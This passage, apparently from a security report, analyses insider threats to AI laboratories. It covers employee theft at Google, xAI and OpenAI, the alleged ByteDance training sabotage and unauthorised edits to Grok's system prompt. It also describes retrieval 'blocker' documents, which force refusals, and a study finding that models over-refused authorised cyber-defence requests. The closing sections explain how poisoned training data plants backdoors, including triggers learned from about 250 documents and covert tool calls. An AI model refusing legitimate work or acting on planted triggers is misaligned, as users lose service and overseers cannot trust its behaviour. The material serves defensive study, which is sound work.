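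Monitoring only the overall refusal rate would miss most of these attacks. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and refuses 2% of them. An attacker plants a string in the template of a clinic that sends 200 requests a day. The clinic's refusals rise from 4 to 196, but the overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.02%. Monitoring each user's refusal rate would catch the attack on the first day.

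Monitoring refusal rates by topic can reveal a poisoned filter or a group of blocked questions, provided the operator compares each topic's rate with its own past rate, because rates differ widely between topics even without an attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition and found that models refused 12.2% of the requests. They refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" and 11.2% of similar prompts without them.

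A blocker can escape even this, because it affects one question among thousands on the same topic. The operator could record which documents the system retrieved before each refusal, then ask the question again with each document left out in turn. If the answer returns when one document is missing, that document is suspect. With five documents per question, this takes five extra runs per refusal. The test that caught the dictionary messages works on the same principle, but neither Shafran and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report trying it on blockers. Ordinary failures would also trigger many of these checks. Li and colleagues left out questions that a model couldn't answer before the attack. Judging by their percentages, this removed almost half of the 200 questions from Natural Questions for GPT-5.2.

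### Checking where documents come from

Shafran and colleagues' blockers are easy to recognise as gibberish. They averaged 291 on a standard measure of how improbable a text is, compared with 16 for ordinary documents. Rewording the user's question before the search reduced the blockers' success rate to between 2 and 16%, but it left the system unable to answer 5 to 14% of the questions it could otherwise answer.

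TabooRAG's documents are ordinary prose, so the operator has to check where they came from as well as how they read. In one test by Li and colleagues, an automatic plausibility check accepted 96.3% of them, but only 14.8% after the researchers removed the invented files, events and dates. An operator could hold back new uploads from unknown accounts, or ignore a claimed legal restriction unless it comes from the legal department. But a review site can't exclude strangers, because they write the reviews, and an employee who hides complaints may be authorised to add documents.

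### Giving users a way to appeal

A user who believes a refusal is wrong should be able to ask for a review by a person or a different model. A review reduces the harm to someone whose holiday photo a guard has labelled as violent crime. Several appeals about the same template, picture or question also help the operator find the cause. An appeal shouldn't override the guard automatically, because people with harmful requests would appeal too. The operator also has to limit appeals per account so that an attacker can't flood the reviewers.

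Users can appeal only if they notice that something went wrong. If a chatbot says its documents don't contain the answer, most people will believe it. A contractor whose bid lands in a spam folder may hear nothing, and the customer doesn't know there was a bid to look for. A daily list of filtered messages, or links to the documents the chatbot retrieved, could help users notice such mistakes.

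## Theft by employees: the Google, xAI and OpenAI cases

Copying files doesn't disrupt anything, so a theft can go unnoticed for a long time. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began uploading confidential documents to a personal account in May 2022. Google discovered the uploads 19 months later.

A jury convicted Ding. In a similar case, the AI company xAI has sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li. In another, Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, faces a criminal charge over a hidden recording device and has pleaded not guilty.

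### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps graphics chips run efficiently in its data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job gave him authorised access to confidential material about the data centres' hardware and software and the models that ran on them. Google limited access to the trade secrets in the case to employees whose work related to them, including Ding.

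Ding copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his company laptop. He then converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account. Google monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network, but prosecutors say this method helped him avoid immediate detection. Because the account was on one of Google's own products, the traffic may also have looked ordinary.

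The files described Google's own machine learning chips, its systems built on another company's graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. As prosecutors describe them, the trade secrets concerned the equipment for training and running models and did not include any model's weights.

Published figures for the theft differ, partly because the case grew. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) refers to more than 500 files and the 2025 version to more than 1,000. Both date the uploads from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Prosecutors later gave a total of 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* mentions only "more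 than two thousand pages" and gives an end date of April 2023. The smaller page count presumably covers only the pages with trade secrets that the jury considered. The April date fits the 2024 charges, which end on 17 April.

The 1,255 documents averaged fewer than four a day over the whole period, so an alarm for sudden large transfers would probably miss them.

### How Google found out

While Ding was uploading, he was looking for work elsewhere. In June 2022 a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded a company in China, Zhisuan, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He did not tell Google about either company.

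On 2 December 2023 Ding, who was in China, uploaded more files to a second personal account. This time Google noticed within six days. Ding told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. He did not mention the earlier uploads. He resigned on 26 December, having already booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. In response, the company suspended his access, locked his laptop and searched his network activity history, which revealed the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

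Google therefore had the records it needed to find the theft, but apparently did not search them thoroughly when it questioned Ding on 8 December. Those three weeks mattered because, according to the trial evidence, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and so after he had signed the statement.

Another control failed because a colleague helped Ding. Google compares where employees log in with where they scan their badges, and raises an alert if the two conflict. On 4, 6 and 8 December another employee scanned Ding's badge at an office in California, which made it look as if he was working there. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* identifies this person as an intern. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that access should need two people depends on the second person objecting to anything improper, which a junior colleague who thinks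 they are doing someone a favour may not do.

### Conviction, partial acquittal and sentence

On 29 January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. For the espionage counts, prosecutors also had to prove that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government.

Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August because the evidence of Ding's intent dated from after the thefts. The thefts that prosecutors had argued at trial ended in April 2023. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as finding that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by September to December 2023. Prosecutors replied that Ding could have had the plan from the start and that his December download was part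 of the same crime. Chhabria answered that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

The seven trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for Ding's conduct. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. The restitution roughly equals the annual salary Rongshu had offered him.

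Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him, Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

xAI, which Elon Musk founded, sued Li in August 2025. Li had been an early engineer at the company and had worked on its chatbot, Grok. The complaint alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal storage system in July, a few days before he resigned, and that he had accepted a job at OpenAI. He had also sold about $7 million of xAI shares. xAI alleges that he renamed files and deleted his browser history to hide the copying, and that he later admitted taking files.

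In September 2025 a federal judge issued a temporary order restricting Li's work on generative AI for a competitor. The order was meant to limit possible harm until the court could examine the evidence, and did not decide whether Li had stolen anything.

If xAI's account is right, Li's copying took far less time than Ding's. Companies often watch employees more closely once they resign, but by then the files would already have been on Li's own storage system.

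### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 a team searching an executive conference room at OpenAI for surveillance equipment found a thumb-sized recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind the television. The FBI's complaint, summarised in The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*, alleges that Alfozan hid it there about two days earlier. For about a month before that, he had allegedly used an AI agent to look up information about meeting rooms and their calendars.

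Unlike Ding, who had permission to read the files he stole, Alfozan was not authorised to enter the conference room, according to Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026). As an employee, however, he could enter the building and walk past the room. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that security cameras recorded him near the room almost a dozen times in September. The room had no camera when the device was placed there.

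The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting, or trying to intercept, spoken communications. The maximum sentence is five years.

OpenAI said it had "no indications" at that time that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. OpenAI, the victim, made this statement early in the investigation, and finding no sign of access does not establish that none took place. The statement also did not cover conversations, which are what a hidden microphone is most likely to capture.

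Prosecutors later alleged that he had captured much of it. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that, according to a court filing of 23 November, investigators found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. Dozens recorded meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, and many included discussions of what "may be trade secrets". He had apparently uploaded some recordings to Dropbox, a file-sharing service. If he installed the recorder on 28 September, most of the September recordings must have come from another device or an earlier installation.

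None of this has led to a charge of theft or spying. The week before that filing, prosecutors had said they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that Judge Alex Tse then ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". The trial is due to begin on 20 January, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

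### What changes when the target is weights

Much of this is ordinary industrial espionage. Engadget's *A former Google engineer was arrested for allegedly stealing AI secrets* compares the Ding case with earlier prosecutions of Apple employees who stole secrets about the company's planned car, one of whom received six months in prison. Engineering documents are valuable in both industries, but the recipient still has to build a product from them.

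Stolen model weights take much less work to use than Ding's documents. A rival with the documents would have had to obtain chips, adapt the software and then pay for training, whereas someone with a copy of a model's weights needs only the chips to run it. The developer can't switch the copy off, and the thief can train it further to remove its refusals.

Stolen weights may also be out of date within months, while a better training method would help a company with every model it builds afterwards. Weights may therefore not always be the most valuable thing to steal, although they are easier to use immediately.

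Their size gives the defender an advantage. Copying a file of *S* bytes over a connection that carries *R* bits per second takes

8 · *S* / *R* seconds,

because each byte has eight bits. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy it out of the data centre in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

If the operator limits all traffic leaving the computers that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, copying the weights takes just over nine days, provided nothing else uses the connection. But customers' answers have to use it too. If the system writes 250,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, those answers take up 8 megabits per second, leaving 2 for the thief. Copying the weights then takes 46 days, during which the connection runs constantly at its limit, and an operator who is watching should notice.

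A thief who could compress the weights to half a byte each would need 23 days, though the copy might perform a little worse. Services that send images or video need a much higher limit on outgoing data, which also makes theft faster. The limit must apply to the combined traffic of all accounts, or a thief could split the file across several of them. The limit is also useless if an employee can plug in a portable drive, since a drive that fits in a pocket can hold a terabyte.

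Limits on outbound bandwidth would hardly have delayed Ding. If his 1,255 documents averaged one megabyte, a connection of 2 megabits per second could have sent them all in under an hour and a half. A thief can also memorize a useful remark from a meeting and take it without sending any data.

### RAND's security levels

The best-known scale for protecting weights comes from the research organisation RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the strongest attack that each should probably stop.

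| Level | Attack it should stop | What it assumes about insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | The attacker has no access at the start |
| 2 | A skilled individual with several weeks and up to $10,000 | The attacker has no access at the start |
| 3 | A criminal group of about ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | An employee may be the attacker |
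| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state agency, with about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million | A state may bribe, threaten or plant employees |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | The same, with years to prepare |

A company at level 2 could therefore have good defences against hackers and still lose its weights to an employee with a grudge. Nevo and colleagues recommend that companies trying to reach level 3 keep the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access to them, and have researchers use the model through interfaces that make the weights difficult to copy. They did not think any company could reach level 5 at the time, and expected that doing so would need help from national security agencies.

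The scale applies only to weights. A company could meet level 3 and still let an engineer copy thousands of pages of chip designs.

### What the laboratories claim to withstand

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have described their protection in terms that are hard to compare. In May 2025 Anthropic announced safeguards under its own "AI Safety Level 3", which is on a different scale from RAND's. The safeguards were meant to protect weights against criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees. They included limits on outbound traffic and a requirement that a second person approve access to weights. They were not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders", the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic defined these as people who have, or can request, lasting access to systems that process the weights.

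The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's security levels. It recommended level 2, which doesn't cover insiders, for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks. It recommended level 3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for those that could automate it. These recommendations did not establish what Google's systems could withstand. After Ding's arrest in 2024, Google said that it had "strict safeguards" against the theft of trade secrets, but his uploads had gone undiscovered for 19 months.

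OpenAI makes the broadest claim. Its statement on Alfozan's arrest, reproduced in Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026), describes a security programme "designed to protect against" threats "from insider risks to cybercriminals to nation states". That range covers every attacker in RAND's table, but a programme designed to stop them may still fail, and the statement gives no security level that an outsider could check. Anthropic promised less, but its statement is more useful for understanding what remains exposed.

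### How much should employees know?

OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said he had written an internal memo calling the company's protection against foreign theft of model weights and research secrets "egregiously insufficient". He believed that sharing the memo with board members contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denied firing him over his security concerns and disputed parts of his account.

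His concern gained some support in July 2024, when the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. As with the alleged recordings, the information came from conversations among researchers.

Companies can restrict those conversations, but doing so slows research. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun to limit information about some projects to people approved to work on them. While the company was developing its o1 reasoning model, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. Under such rules, one team can spend weeks on an idea that another team has already tried and abandoned, and fewer people can notice a mistake.

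Strict controls on copying a model's weights should slow most researchers relatively little, because they need to run the model but have no reason to download the complete file. People who study a model's internal workings need deeper access, which the company could provide on monitored machines. Restricting the exchange of ideas hinders research more, because researchers need to share ideas to do their jobs. It also works less well, since departing employees remember the ideas they learned.

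Companies can also use secrecy rules against employees who aren't thieves. On 9 October 2026, the day of Alfozan's arrest, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for violating its policies on sensitive information. The company called this a "significant breach of trust", and the researchers published a letter giving their own account of the dismissals. Companies need to be able to enforce confidentiality, but employees who expect punishment for any disclosure may hesitate to report a real security problem.

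### Suspicion by nationality

Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI's human resources department told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. The concern about prejudice is reasonable even if the espionage is real. In 2022 the US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme of prosecutions, partly because it had created the impression that the department treated people with ties to China more harshly. Ding's lawyers argued that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, but the judge rejected this in June 2026, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

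In the OpenAI case, Alfozan's nationality quickly became part of the accusation. When prosecutors announced the single eavesdropping charge, Attorney General Todd Blanche described an "alleged attempt by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications". Six weeks later, prosecutors still had not charged Alfozan with theft or with acting for Saudi Arabia.

*OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* (Metz and Mekelburg) reports that prosecutors pointed to the staffer's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who was trying to recruit him for an AI project. The Saudi consulate had offered to pay his full bond. Prosecutors also noted that he and his family had held one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia, dated three days after his arrest. His lawyers replied that his wife had to leave because her permission to stay was running out, and that he had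 been a US permanent resident since 2020 and was about to become a citizen.

The consulate's offer is unusual, but trips home, relatives abroad and job offers from the country where someone grew up are common among foreign engineers. A company that treated these as warning signs would suspect a large part of its staff. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 employees, 400 of them from one country, and three employees are thieves, two of them from that group. Watching only the 400 would put 398 innocent people under suspicion and miss the third thief.

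Rules about conduct avoid this problem and often detect more. Google already automatically limited network access for employees travelling to China, North Korea or Iran, whatever their nationality, though Ding still uploaded files from China. A rule against sending design documents to personal accounts would also apply to everyone. If Google had enforced one in May 2022, it could have caught Ding before Rongshu offered him a job.

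## Employees who altered a model: ByteDance and xAI

Ding only needed permission to read files. Many employees of an AI company can also change things, such as the code of a training run, the machines it runs on or the system prompt of the finished product. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accused an intern of using that access to sabotage a research project. In 2025 xAI twice blamed an improper system prompt edit for what its chatbot Grok told the public.

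### The intern at ByteDance

Tian Keyu, a student at Peking University, was an intern on ByteDance's commercial technology team. The company dismissed him in August 2024 and explained why in a notice to all staff on 5 November. According to *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, the company alleged that Tian was unhappy with how the team shared out its resources, and that in June and July he wrote and altered code to attack the training of a research project's models.

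By then a more dramatic version had been circulating for weeks in anonymous posts on Chinese social media. The posts, as summarised by Fortune (2024), described a trainee who injected code into a cluster of graphics cards and changed parameters, causing up to $10 million in damage. Some claimed that he sat in meetings about the problem "pretending to be clueless". Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* mentions a rumour that the sabotage affected more than 8,000 cards. An anonymous commenter quoted in Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model* said the sabotage had gone on for several months.

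ByteDance confirmed the interference but called the reported scale a serious exaggeration. It said the intern had disrupted one team's research project without affecting its commercial products or large models. The company had an interest in playing down the damage, but the rumoured figures are large for a single research project. If a card costs $2 an hour, $10 million pays for 5 million hours, or about 26 days on 8,000 cards.

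When ByteDance sued Tian in November 2024, it asked for much less: 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), a further 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology (TechNode, 2024). According to company insiders, ByteDance had first left the matter to his university, but sued because he kept denying the attack, blamed another intern and complained to the police about false rumours.

The court found Tian in breach of contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) and give up all his wages, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, which relays a Bloomberg report from October 2026. The court awarded one-sixteenth of the damages ByteDance had claimed.

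Tian told Bloomberg that he had behaved wrongly, but he admitted to less than the notice alleged. He said he had shut down a program that another intern was running, to free computing power for other researchers, and called it payback. Either version could be a breach of contract, so the award alone doesn't establish that he altered anyone's code. By the time of the interview, investors had put nearly $30 million into his new company.

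### Denial of service from inside

Both versions describe a denial of service. In Tian's version, one user of a shared cluster stops another user's job and takes the capacity, while in ByteDance's, the jobs keep running but produce nothing useful. An outsider would need to send a great many requests to waste that much computing, but an employee can do it with a few lines of code because the company's own training program uses up the capacity.

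The loss depends mainly on how soon somebody notices. Training programs save their progress at intervals in files called checkpoints. If a run uses 1,000 cards and saves a checkpoint every four hours, someone who crashes it at a random moment destroys two hours of work on average. That is 2,000 card-hours, or $4,000 at $2 per card-hour.

If the saboteur instead quietly corrupts the run on day 5 and the team finds out on day 30, the team has to go back to the checkpoint from day 5. It loses 25 × 24 × 1,000 = 600,000 card-hours, or $1.2 million, which is 300 times the cost of the crash. The model is also 25 days late, and no other project could use the cards during those days.

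### Why sabotage looks like bad luck

Training runs go wrong even without sabotage. Hardware fails, programs crash, and most new research ideas don't work. Even without tampering, two runs of the same program usually end with slightly different scores, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Sabotage that makes results slightly worse therefore resembles problems researchers see every week.

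聯合新聞網 repeats another outlet's claim that Tian put destructive code into a shared model at ByteDance, which made training results fluctuate, and that an internal machine learning team could not find the cause. Cybersecurity Help attributes a similar account of the team's difficulties to the Chinese news outlet Jiemian. Both reports are second-hand and resemble the anonymous posts, so all of them may have the same origin.

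Sabotage can be hard to detect from test scores. Suppose a model's score averages 80 points over many honest runs, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1 point. If sabotage lowers the average to 79 without changing the spread, a sabotaged run would still beat an honest one about 24% of the time, so comparing one run of each would provide very little evidence.

The team could instead train *n* models with the suspect code and *n* with a clean version, and compare the two averages. Chance alone makes the difference between those averages vary with a standard deviation of

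√(2/*n*) points.

By the usual convention, the team accepts a 5% risk of seeing an effect where there is none, so the difference has to exceed 1.96 of these units. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true difference has to be a further 0.84 units larger, or 2.80 in all. The true difference here is 1 point, so

1 = 2.80 × √(2/*n*), which gives *n* = 2 × 2.80² ≈ 16.

The team therefore needs about 16 runs in each group, or 32 altogether. The number rises quickly as the damage gets smaller, and if sabotage lowers performance by only half a standard deviation, each group needs about 63 runs. This is inconvenient for a small experiment that takes an hour on one card, but impossible for a company that can afford to train its largest model only once. The company could run the comparison on smaller models, but a careful saboteur could write code that acts only in large runs.

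The team also has to know what to test. If it suspects 20 recent code changes and tests each one separately at the 5% level, it should expect one false alarm even when all 20 are harmless, so a positive result is a poor basis for accusing a colleague. Evidence that doesn't depend on chance, such as a record of who edited a file or stopped a job, is more useful. Testing the finished model can't replace these records, because inspection misses some changes.

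### Two edits to Grok's instructions

The changes to Grok were much easier to find. In February 2025, users discovered that its system prompt contained the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk owns xAI, and Grok had been naming him in answers about who spreads misinformation. VentureBeat credits the discovery to a user called Wyatt Walls, who posted screenshots.

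Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. According to Fortune (2025), he told users that an employee had seen negative posts on X, "thought it would help", and had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation. eWeek reports that he also said code reviewers had missed the edit and Musk had no part in it. If his account is right, the employee was careless rather than malicious. The Decoder (2025) reported both the instruction and its reversal on 23 February, so the edit did not last long once users had noticed it. It is less clear how long it had been in place before that.

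The second change, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, affected the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Gizmodo reports that Grok began answering innocuous questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* says this continued for several hours. Users who asked about another subject and got a paragraph on South Africa had no usable answer, so the edit also made Grok partly unavailable to them.

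xAI called the May change an "unauthorised modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and broke company policy. The person responsible had got around the existing review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI named nobody in either case, although a few months later it publicly sued Xuechen Li over copied files.

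Outsiders have only xAI's word that the edits were unauthorised. Platformer notes long-standing questions about whether Musk or his deputies adjust Grok for political reasons, and a company in that position would prefer to blame a lone employee. These are reasons to want records that someone outside xAI can check, though they aren't evidence that its account is false.

### Whether the promised controls worked

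After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised to add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and to set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

xAI did publish the prompts, as The Decoder confirms. A published file is a useful control only if it matches what the servers are running, and a reader of GitHub can't verify that. The new checks and the monitoring team are internal, so outsiders can judge them only by what Grok does.

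The Decoder reports that Grok also questioned the accepted death toll of the Holocaust, and that xAI had not clarified whether the edit of 14 May was responsible. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic remarks on X. xAI apologised, this time blaming an update that had been live for 16 hours rather than a rogue employee.

The July failure could have happened even if xAI kept its promise to review changes, because a review can stop an unapproved edit but not a bad edit that the company approves. The monitoring team should have helped in both situations, and 16 hours is a long time for a failure to last on a service that is supposed to be watched day and night.

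### Review and approval

According to ByteDance, the tampering there affected long training runs whose results were uncertain anyway. The Grok edits were a few lines of text that took effect for every user at once, so they were more immediately harmful but also easier to find and undo. An operator can restore an old prompt in minutes, but has to restart a corrupted training run from the last good checkpoint.

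Code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it takes effect, suits prompts well because anyone can read them. The February instruction was a single plain sentence, and a careful reviewer should have objected to it. Babuschkin's account suggests that a review took place and failed. Software reviewers look for programming errors, and this sentence contained none, so xAI needed someone whose job was to ask whether Grok should follow the instruction.

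Automatic tests would have helped with the May edit. Before a new prompt goes live, a program could ask the model 200 ordinary questions and check whether the answers stay on topic. If the edit spoiled one answer in ten, at least one answer in the test would almost certainly be off topic. The February edit affected only questions about misinformation. If one question in a thousand was about misinformation, a random set of 200 would have had only an 18% chance of including any.

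Under two-person approval, the system releases a change only after someone other than its author approves it. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key rule applied to editing. It should have stopped the May edit if the servers had enforced it. A written policy was evidently not enough, because xAI already had a review process and someone bypassed it. The rule might not have stopped the February edit, since a second person can miss what the reviewers missed.

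Requiring approval for prompt changes takes very little time, because operators seldom change prompts and each change takes minutes to read. The main objection is that operators sometimes need to act fast. In the same week as the February incident, Grok generated responses stating that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty, and xAI fixed this by adding a line to the prompt, as Futurism describes. An operator could let one person on duty restore an earlier approved prompt alone, but require a second person to approve new text. Under that rule, one person could have reversed both disputed edits, but the death-penalty fix would have had to wait for a colleague's approval.

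Requiring review is harder for research code. If 20 researchers each make five changes a day and each review takes ten minutes, reviewing takes almost 17 hours a day, the full working time of two people. Most of those changes affect only the researcher's own experiment, so it makes more sense to require approval for expensive runs and for changes to the libraries and model files that everyone uses.

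Model files belong on that list because some common formats can contain code that runs when a colleague loads the file. If Tian did put destructive code into a shared model, a reviewer who read only the project's source code would not have seen it. Formats that store only numbers cannot carry such code.

A cluster can prevent what Tian admits without any of this, by letting only a job's owner or an administrator stop the job and recording who did. This restriction is the simplest form of least privilege. It fails when colleagues share an account or the intern has administrator rights, which small research teams often allow for convenience.

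### Signatures and repeatable runs

Companies can digitally sign system prompts, training settings and model files to detect edits made after approval. The release system computes a signature from the approved file and a secret key, and the server checks the signature before loading the file. If anyone has changed even one character, the check fails and the server keeps the last valid version.

A signature check would have blocked the May edit if that edit bypassed review by changing the prompt directly on the server. It would not have stopped the February edit if reviewers had let it through, because the system would have signed the bad sentence with the rest of the prompt. A signature covers only the signed file, so a program that adds text to the prompt later needs its own protection. Whoever controls the key can sign anything, so the people who write the prompts should not control it.

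Signatures can show that a training run started with the approved code, but not that nobody interfered with it while it was running. To check for interference, the team can make the run reproducible by recording the code, data, software versions and random seed, so that a second run should produce exactly the same weights. The team can then look for a single mismatch instead of comparing the 32 runs to tell sabotage from chance.

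The team can check a run by repeating only part of it. Suppose a run has 500 segments, each between one checkpoint and the next, and someone tampered with 50 of them. If the team repeats 22 segments chosen at random, it has a 90% chance of including at least one of the 50, and it uses only 4.4% more computing than the original run. It can do this while the run is still going, which limits how many days of work it could lose.

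Repeating a computation exactly is difficult on graphics cards, because they add many numbers in parallel and the order can change from run to run. The order affects the result because of rounding. A machine that keeps three digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice gets 100 both times, but if it first adds 0.4 and 0.4 and then adds 100, it gets 101. Developers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows the computation. Otherwise they have to tolerate small differences, and a saboteur can try to keep any changes within that tolerance.

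If Tian had submitted altered code to the project in the ordinary way, every repeated run would have given the same bad result, and only someone who read the code could have found the sabotage. Repeating the run would have exposed changes he made to a program while it was running, which would not have appeared in the code on file. A team that wants protection against both kinds of sabotage has to review its code and repeat its runs.

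Signed approvals would also help show whether one person made an edit alone or a manager approved it, a question xAI left open. The record would need to list who approved each prompt and when, in a form outsiders can verify.

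## Backdoors planted by people who supply data or run training

Reviewing code and repeating training runs will not reveal a backdoor that comes from the training data, because the code is what the team approved and a second run on the same data produces the same backdoored model. The person responsible may never have had access to the company's computers.

### How a model learns a backdoor

If enough training examples pair an unusual phrase with a particular response, the model can reduce its errors by learning to give that response when the phrase appears. The other examples don't correct this because they don't contain the phrase, but they keep the model's behaviour normal when the phrase is absent.

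Accuracy tests miss the backdoor because the test questions don't contain the trigger. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors in simple image classifiers worked at least 96.7% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary pictures of handwritten digits changed by at most 1.15 percentage points. A longer test hardly helps if the trigger is rare. If one request in ten million contains it, a test of 10,000 ordinary requests has a 0.1% chance of including it, and even then a single odd answer would look like a normal error.

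### Three positions of access

A data supplier contributes examples, usually a small share of the data, but has no part in training the model. Suppliers include people who write web pages, workers who label pictures, and the attackers who sent poisoned email to the SpamBayes filter.

A contractor who fine-tunes a model receives its weights, trains it further and returns the result. The contractor can use any data, edit the weights directly, or change the goal of the training, as in sponge poisoning. The customer still has the original model for comparison.

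An engineer who controls the whole training process can also choose the random numbers it starts from, and may maintain the logs and run the final tests. Unlike Tian's alleged sabotage at ByteDance, a well-made backdoor leaves the results looking normal, so colleagues have no failed experiment to investigate.

Research on defences has mostly assumed that the attacker supplies data. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that studies typically poison 5% of the data or less, because a supplier has to avoid notice. Someone who builds the model can poison all of the data, which may defeat a defence that works at 5%.

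### The 250-document experiment

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Earlier studies of poisoning at this stage assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker needs so many poisoned documents. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and larger models generally got more. Each set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.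 The backdoor was meant to cause a denial of service by making the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results, which measures how improbable a text is. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

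The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor worked about equally well in both models, so adding clean text did little to weaken it. A larger training set may even help an attacker, because it draws on more sources that strangers can edit.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether they were mixed with 1,000 harmless examples or 100,000.

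Other work suggests that the required number depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make an agent call tools secretly. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half the data. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, although the number needed here was higher.

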